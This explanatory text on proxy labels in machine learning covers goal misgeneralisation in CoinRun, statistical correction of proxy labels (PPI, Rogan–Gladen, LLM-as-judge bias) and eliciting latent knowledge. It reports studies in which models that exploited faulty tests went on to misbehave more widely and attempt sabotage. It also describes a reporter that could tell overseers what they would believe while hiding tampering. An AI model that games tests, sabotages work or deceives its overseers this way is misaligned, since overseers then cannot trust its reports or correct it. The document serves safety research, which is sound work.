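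When the researchers moved the coin, they distinguished between two kinds of failure. Some agents got stuck or died, while others avoided every obstacle, passed the coin and reached the end. Only the second kind is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something other than the intended goal. Placing the coin at a random position in a small share of the training levels made this failure less common, and larger shares reduced it further. These levels are conflict cases, which have the same effect in image classification.

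The researchers also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents tended to go to the gem, which suggests they had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this preference by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They concluded that agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining an agent with only a different random seed could change its preference, so one trained agent is not enough to establish which goal a training method will produce.

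### One problem or two

Researchers disagree about whether a wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal are separate problems. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) treat them as separate in *Goal Misgeneralization*, arguing that correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals. In CoinRun, describing the coin more precisely in the reward would have changed nothing, since the agent would have received the same rewards in every training level. The agent needed different training levels. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded reaching the end of the level, they would have had to change the reward, because different levels would not have helped.

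The opposing argument, based on the same fact, is that both failures come from feedback that did not distinguish the intended behaviour from an alternative. Training uses only the rewards the agent receives, and "reward for the coin" and "reward for the end" are identical throughout CoinRun's training levels. Someone who calls the reward correct has to imagine levels that the agent never played. Turner (2022) criticises the division for a different reason in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He argues that designers need a training process that produces good behaviour, rather than a reward that is right in every conceivable situation and an agent that adopts it as a goal. An imperfect reward may be enough to produce that behaviour.

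The distinction matters when repairing a system because the two faults respond differently to more training. If the coin moves and training continues with the same reward, an agent that learned to run right will lose reward and may correct itself. If the reward itself is wrong, more training makes the behaviour worse.

The two can also occur in sequence. A reward model trained on accurate human choices may still wrongly learn to rely on length, and a policy trained with that reward model then receives a wrong reward. Training the policy for longer won't fix this, but new comparisons for the reward model might.

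Recent experiments with language models support keeping the questions separate. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Models did not do this when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. The code was insecure in both cases, so the code alone does not determine what a model learns from it. These models learned from examples rather than from rewards.

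MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found something similar with rewards when they trained models on programming tasks whose tests accepted some incorrect solutions. Models that learned to exploit this also behaved badly elsewhere, and some attempted sabotage. Further safety training with chat-style prompts produced good behaviour in chats, but the bad behaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions over many steps. As in CoinRun, the training did not include situations where the intended behaviour differed from a narrower version of it.

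When the training prompt instead described exploiting the tests as acceptable, the models still exploited them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The faulty reward was the same, so a developer can sometimes change what a model learns from a bad reward without fixing the reward. Preventing the models from exploiting the tests also prevented the wider misbehaviour, which means the misbehaviour originated in the faulty reward. Because the researchers had given the models information about how to exploit the tests, the experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

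## When few or no cases can be labelled directly

Direct labels often cost too much to collect for more than a few cases. A small random sample of them can still correct a large set of proxy labels. Without such a sample, the designer has to make assumptions about how the proxy labels are wrong. If people can label only the easy cases, even perfect labels may not distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports what people would believe.

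### Correcting a proxy with a small sample

Suppose a designer has umbrella labels for a large collection of photographs from city A and wants to know what share of them show rain. Counting umbrellas gives 30.5%. The designer then looks up rain gauge readings for 200 random photographs from the collection. If the sample mirrors the collection, six of the 200 show rain without an umbrella and seven show an umbrella without rain. Counting umbrellas therefore overstates the share by one photograph in 200, or 0.5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30.0%.

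In general, let *P* be the proxy label, *Y* the direct label, *N* the size of the large set and *n* the size of the sample. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - P_j)$$

The first term is the average proxy label over the large set, and the second is the average of the direct label minus the proxy label over the sample. Machine-learning researchers call the method prediction-powered inference (PPI) because the proxy labels are usually a model's predictions. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians published the same formula in 1976. The estimate is unbiased however poor the proxy is, as long as the sample is random.

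A poor proxy can still make the estimate less precise. If the large set is big enough for its own sampling error not to matter, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-P)}{n}}$$

In city A, the direct and proxy labels agree for 93.5% of photographs, and the variance of their difference is 0.065. With 200 direct labels, the standard error is 0.018, compared with 0.032 for an estimate that ignores the umbrellas. An estimate from gauge readings alone would need about 650 of them to reach a standard error of 0.018.

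In city B, umbrellas appear in 45% of photographs, and the sample would lower this by 35 points to the correct 10%. But 37% of the photographs are conflict cases, which makes the correction imprecise. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.035, compared with 0.021 for the direct labels alone, so the designer would do better to ignore the umbrellas. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the proxy helps only if its variance is less than twice its covariance with the direct label. City A meets this condition (0.21 against 0.36), but city B does not (0.25 against 0.09).

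The designer can avoid the loss by giving the proxy less weight, as Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic propose in *PPI++* (2023):

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar P_{\text{large set}} - \bar P_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

A weight λ of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the proxy. The best weight equals the covariance of the two labels divided by the variance of the proxy. This weight is 0.84 in city A and 0.18 in city B.

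| Standard error with 200 direct labels | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct labels only | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| Proxy with full weight | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Proxy with the best weight | 0.017 | 0.020 |

With the best weight, the umbrellas in city B are worth about 20 extra gauge readings. But the designer has to estimate that weight from the sample, and the estimate is unreliable when the sample is tiny. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data, in which weighting helps only if the correlation between proxy and property exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of direct labels. City B's correlation is 0.30, so the sample would need more than 13 direct labels for weighting to help. Rain is a yes-or-no property, so the rule is only a rough guide here.

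### Mistakes that a larger sample won't fix

If the proxy labels come from a model trained on the same sample, the correction will be too small, because the model makes unusually few errors on examples it has already seen. Song and colleagues showed this with house prices predicted from satellite images, where reusing the training data made the confidence intervals too narrow. A designer with no other data can split the sample into parts and get each part's proxy labels from a model trained on the other parts.

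Comparisons between groups need a separate correction for each group. Suppose the designer pools samples from both cities and applies the average correction to each city. This subtracts the same number from both umbrella rates, so the difference between them doesn't change. City B still appears to have 14.5 points more rain than city A, when it actually has 20 points less. Mozer derives this bias for randomised trials in which a model scores essays or other texts. It equals the difference between the model's average errors in the two groups, and collecting more direct labels doesn't reduce it.

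### Borrowing error rates from another place

If city B has no rain gauge, the designer may try to use what is known about umbrellas in city A. There, umbrellas appear in 90% of rainy photographs (the proxy's sensitivity, *q*₁) and are absent from 95% of dry ones (its specificity, *q*₀). If the true share of rain is θ, the share of photographs with umbrellas should be

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

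Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from epidemiology and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With city B's umbrella rate of 45%, the formula gives 0.40/0.85, or 47% rain. The true figure is 10%, so the corrected estimate is slightly worse than the original 45%. Sensitivity is 90% in both cities, but specificity falls to 60% in city B. The extra parasols there add 31.5 points to the umbrella rate. The formula counts these points as rain, and dividing by 0.85 increases the error to 37 points.

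The designer could instead assume that photographs with umbrellas are as likely to show rain in city B as in city A, and likewise for photographs without umbrellas. In city A, 88.5% of photographs with umbrellas and 4.3% of those without show rain, and applying these shares to city B gives an estimate of 42%. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) explains that any estimate for a new dataset without direct labels depends on assuming either fixed error rates or fixed shares like these. City B violates both assumptions. In a dry month in city A, with 10% rain and unchanged umbrella habits, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give exactly 10% and the second method about 16%. When the property produces the proxy, as rain brings out umbrellas, fixed error rates are the more natural assumption.

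Wu and Resnick suggest checking an assumption with two independent classifiers. If a detector of wet paving had the same error rates in both cities, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give 10% with that detector and 47% with umbrellas. The designer would see from the difference that something was wrong, but not which figure was right. If two detectors both mistook parasols for umbrellas, they would give the same wrong answer, and the designer would not notice the error.

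Developers run the same risk when they use one language model, the judge, to mark another model's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality by *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to correctness. *J* is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a *J* near 0 magnifies any error in the borrowed rates.

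Fiedler tested two judges on answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

| Subject and judge | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's biology answers than Qwen's, so the Gemma judge favouring its own family can't be the whole explanation. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models reversed the result and gave a confidence interval that excluded the correct answer. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model being compared, which requires some of the labelling that borrowing was meant to save.

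### Diagnosing a shift before correcting it

In July 2026, researchers at Meta described software that checks a proxy before applying any correction. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, divide the checks into four levels:

- whether the directly labelled cases resemble the whole population;
- whether the proxy agrees with the property case by case;
- whether the two give the same overall estimate;
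- whether their relationship has been stable across earlier places, periods or experiments.

The first level matters because directly labelled cases are seldom a random sample. Researchers wanted to estimate what share of accounts on Meta's messaging platform were scams. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, mostly ones that other systems had flagged, and had classified 31.9% of those they reviewed as scams. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of account that were rare in the review queue, the estimate fell to 3.0%.

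The best way to see why even the 3.0% is doubtful is to look at the weights. If 190 labelled cases have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{690^2}{25{,}190} \approx 19$$

so the 200 labels are worth about 19. The scam data failed this check. The reweighting also lowered the share of scams that the three candidate proxies detected to between 17% and 32%, and the team rejected all three. Applying PPI to one of them without reweighting would have given 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted figure. The company altered its published numbers slightly for confidentiality, so they illustrate the method better than they measure scams.

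Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting a proxy can increase its expected squared error. The correction pays off only if the proxy's bias is larger than the random error that the correction adds:

$$|\text{bias}| > \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-P)}{n}}$$

In city A, the bias of the umbrella rate is 0.005, and the correction from 200 direct labels adds a standard error of 0.018, so the raw umbrella rate is the better estimate until the sample reaches about 2,600 labels. But the designer doesn't know the bias, and a sample of 200 couldn't reliably distinguish a bias of half a percentage point from one of three. A check that finds no significant bias is therefore not a good reason to skip the correction. Unlike the raw rate, the corrected estimate also has a confidence interval that accounts for the proxy's errors.

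The fourth level addresses the problem of borrowing error rates from city A. Meta used it on a model that immediately predicts a measure of non-payment that takes more than 60 days to mature. In 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effects explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects and had the same sign as the actual effects in 23. The predictions were poor for individual cases but useful on average, so Meta uses them to decide whether an effect is positive, not how large it is. Four disagreements in 27 is a substantial number, although noise in the mature outcome probably accounts for some of them.

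These checks need data from earlier settings, and the software treats results from fewer than five as unreliable. Even a long record of stable umbrella habits would not rule out a new change, such as a fashion for parasols. A few gauge readings from city B would be more informative than any number of readings from city A.

### Training on labels with known error rates

Estimating how often it rains is easier than training a model to recognise rain in a particular photograph. When a designer has only proxy labels but knows their error rates, a corrected loss can compensate for the errors during training. Let α be the share of negative cases with a positive label, and β the share of positive cases with a negative label. For a prediction *f*, the corrected losses are

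$$\tilde\ell(f,1) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\ell(f,1) - \beta\,\ell(f,0)}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

$$\tilde\ell(f,0) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,\ell(f,0) - \alpha\,\ell(f,1)}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

Here ℓ(*f*, 1) is the usual loss when the answer is "rain" and ℓ(*f*, 0) the usual loss when it is "dry". City B's rates are α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, so a positive label contributes 1.2ℓ(*f*, 1) − 0.2ℓ(*f*, 0) and a negative one contributes 1.8ℓ(*f*, 0) − 0.8ℓ(*f*, 1). Dry cases get a positive label 40% of the time. Their average loss is therefore

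$$0.4\,[1.2\,\ell(f,1) - 0.2\,\ell(f,0)] + 0.6\,[1.8\,\ell(f,0) - 0.8\,\ell(f,1)] = \ell(f,0)$$

which is what correct labels would have given.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend this "backward" correction to any number of classes and compare it with a "forward" correction, which adjusts the prediction instead of the loss. If the model gives a 20% chance of rain, the forward method converts this into a 50% chance of a positive label (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) and compares that with the label. The forward method did better in their experiments. It avoids dividing by 1 − α − β, a step that exaggerates random fluctuations when the labels are poor.

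The designer can estimate the error rates from a small directly labelled sample. Patrini and colleagues also describe how to estimate them without such a sample, if some examples certainly belong to a class. For instance, the share of positive labels among photographs that are unmistakably dry is an estimate of α. They found that errors in estimating the rates were the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

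Both corrections assume that, among cases with the same true answer, labelling errors do not depend on the input. Umbrella labels violate this assumption completely, because the umbrella is visible in the photograph. A model trained with the forward method fits the labels best by predicting rain with certainty whenever it detects an umbrella and dry weather with certainty otherwise, so the correction still produces an umbrella detector.

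Suppose instead that someone recorded the umbrellas in the next street, out of the camera's view. The correction would work if parasol use were unrelated to anything in the picture, but people put up parasols in sunshine, which the picture shows. If umbrellas are up on 75% of bright dry days and 5% of overcast dry days, and the two are equally common, α is still 0.4 on average. If it never rains in bright light, 75% of bright photographs have a positive label, and the corrected model gives them a 70% chance of rain (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75). Loss correction therefore corrects for random labelling mistakes, but not for proxy errors that follow a pattern in the input.

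### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Label error rates can also depend on what an organisation does with the prediction. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give the example of a patient who is left out of a care programme and has an undiagnosed heart attack. In the programme, the patient might have avoided the heart attack, but closer monitoring might have led a doctor to record one by mistake.

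Guerdan and colleagues returned to the hospital data in which medical cost stood in for illness. Among patients without high medical need, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% overall and 64% of those enrolled in the programme. Among patients with high need, cost missed 38% overall and 13% of those enrolled. They note that this is consistent with the closer supervision enrolled patients receive, which adds to their costs. But the hospital chose patients partly for their high predicted costs, so the figures don't show how much of the difference the programme caused.

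Using the overall rates for enrolled patients can produce nonsense. If half of them truly have high need, cost will indicate high need for 75.5% (0.5 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.64). Correcting this with the rates for all patients gives

$$\frac{0.755 - 0.37}{1 - 0.37 - 0.38} = 1.54$$

or 154% of patients in need. The enrolled patients' own rates give the correct 50%.

Separate error rates solve only part of the problem, because the outcome of enrolment is recorded only for people who enrolled, and they differ from everyone else. Guerdan and colleagues therefore combine the corrected loss with weights. If π(*x*) is the probability that a patient with characteristics *x* enrols, each enrolled patient gets the weight

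$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{enrolled})}{\pi(x)}$$

If 80% of 1,000 patients aged over 70 enrol, and 20% of 1,000 younger patients do, overall enrolment is 50%. Dividing this by each group's enrolment rate gives a weight of 0.625 for older patients who enrolled and 2.5 for younger ones. The 800 older patients then count as 500, as do the 200 younger ones, which matches the equal numbers in the population. Patients who did not enrol get corresponding weights in a second model, which predicts outcomes without the programme.

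This requires the data to contain everything that influenced both enrolment and the outcome. If doctors enrolled patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the weights won't remove the difference. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of enrolling and of not enrolling. If enrolment follows a strict cut-off, weighting can't supply the missing outcomes for people below it. Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments using data from real trials in health care and employment, with partly simulated outcomes. They found that correcting only the labels or only the effect of the decision left considerable errors.

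### When only the easy cases can be labelled

A random sample of direct labels includes hard cases in proportion to their number. But sometimes people can't determine the truth about hard cases, however much time or money they spend, because they don't understand what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

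The system's predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief replace it with a fake, or alter the camera so that it shows a diamond regardless, and all of them can produce the same video. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, but the people watching can't see it.

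A developer could add a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". The training examples would come from a weaker system whose plans are simple enough that people can follow them and answer every question correctly. The developer hopes the reporter will also answer correctly about plans that people can't follow.

Two reporters would fit this training data equally well. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person who saw the actions and the video would believe. In the easy cases people are always right, so the two reporters give the same answers. When a plan includes tampering too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator answers "no" and the human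 simulator answers "yes".

The labels in this example are direct and correct, and human belief is a proxy feature that matches them in every training case. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator fits the labels better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

One proposed remedy is to create conflict cases on purpose. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would get this training example wrong, while the direct translator would get it right.

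Christiano and colleagues then describe a reporter that defeats the remedy by simulating an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. Such an observer detects whatever the operator did, because the operator also relied on human knowledge, so this reporter fits all the new examples. But the reporter still fails if a more capable system exploits a physical effect that no human understands. The training data can't include such a case, since no person could have devised or labelled it.

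It is also unsafe to rely on training to prefer the simpler reporter, even though models often learn the more available of two matching features. The complexity the human simulator needs depends only on how people understand the world, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. But the rules for translating the predictor's information into human terms may become more complex, until the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

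These arguments show that a method can fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it would fail, because they want methods that keep working for systems far more capable than people. Someone who needs a method only for present systems could reasonably ask how often trained models behave like the human simulator, and would need experiments to find out.

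### Experiments on detecting false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns part of the problem into a test. Each case in its four text datasets comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are correct in a trusted set, but in an untrusted set they may all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something tampered with them. A detector has to tell these two cases apart without correct labels for the untrusted set.

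The researchers' best detectors beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers could score the detectors because they knew the truth about every case, but nobody could do this for tampering that people don't understand.

Other experiments tested whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on questions as easy as primary-school science and tested them on questions up to university level. The models often did about as well as models trained on the hard questions. Labelling easy questions can even be a better use of a budget, since hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes.

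That result is encouraging about ability but does little to distinguish the two reporters. A model that gives the correct answer to a university question may be reporting the truth or what an expert would say, because experts know the answers. Mallen and colleagues came closer to separating the two in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes to look for the correct answer in the activations. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. A correct answer can therefore remain readable inside a model that outputs a wrong one, at least when researchers trained the error in deliberately and the models are small by current standards.

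A developer can sometimes learn the truth about a hard case later, for example by opening the vault and testing the diamond. Even a few such cases are valuable, because those in which people were fooled are conflict cases. If a reporter is right about all 30 cases in which people were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on such cases runs from 0 to about 11%. The interval doesn't apply to new kinds of tampering, which a system that selects plans by how good they look may favour.
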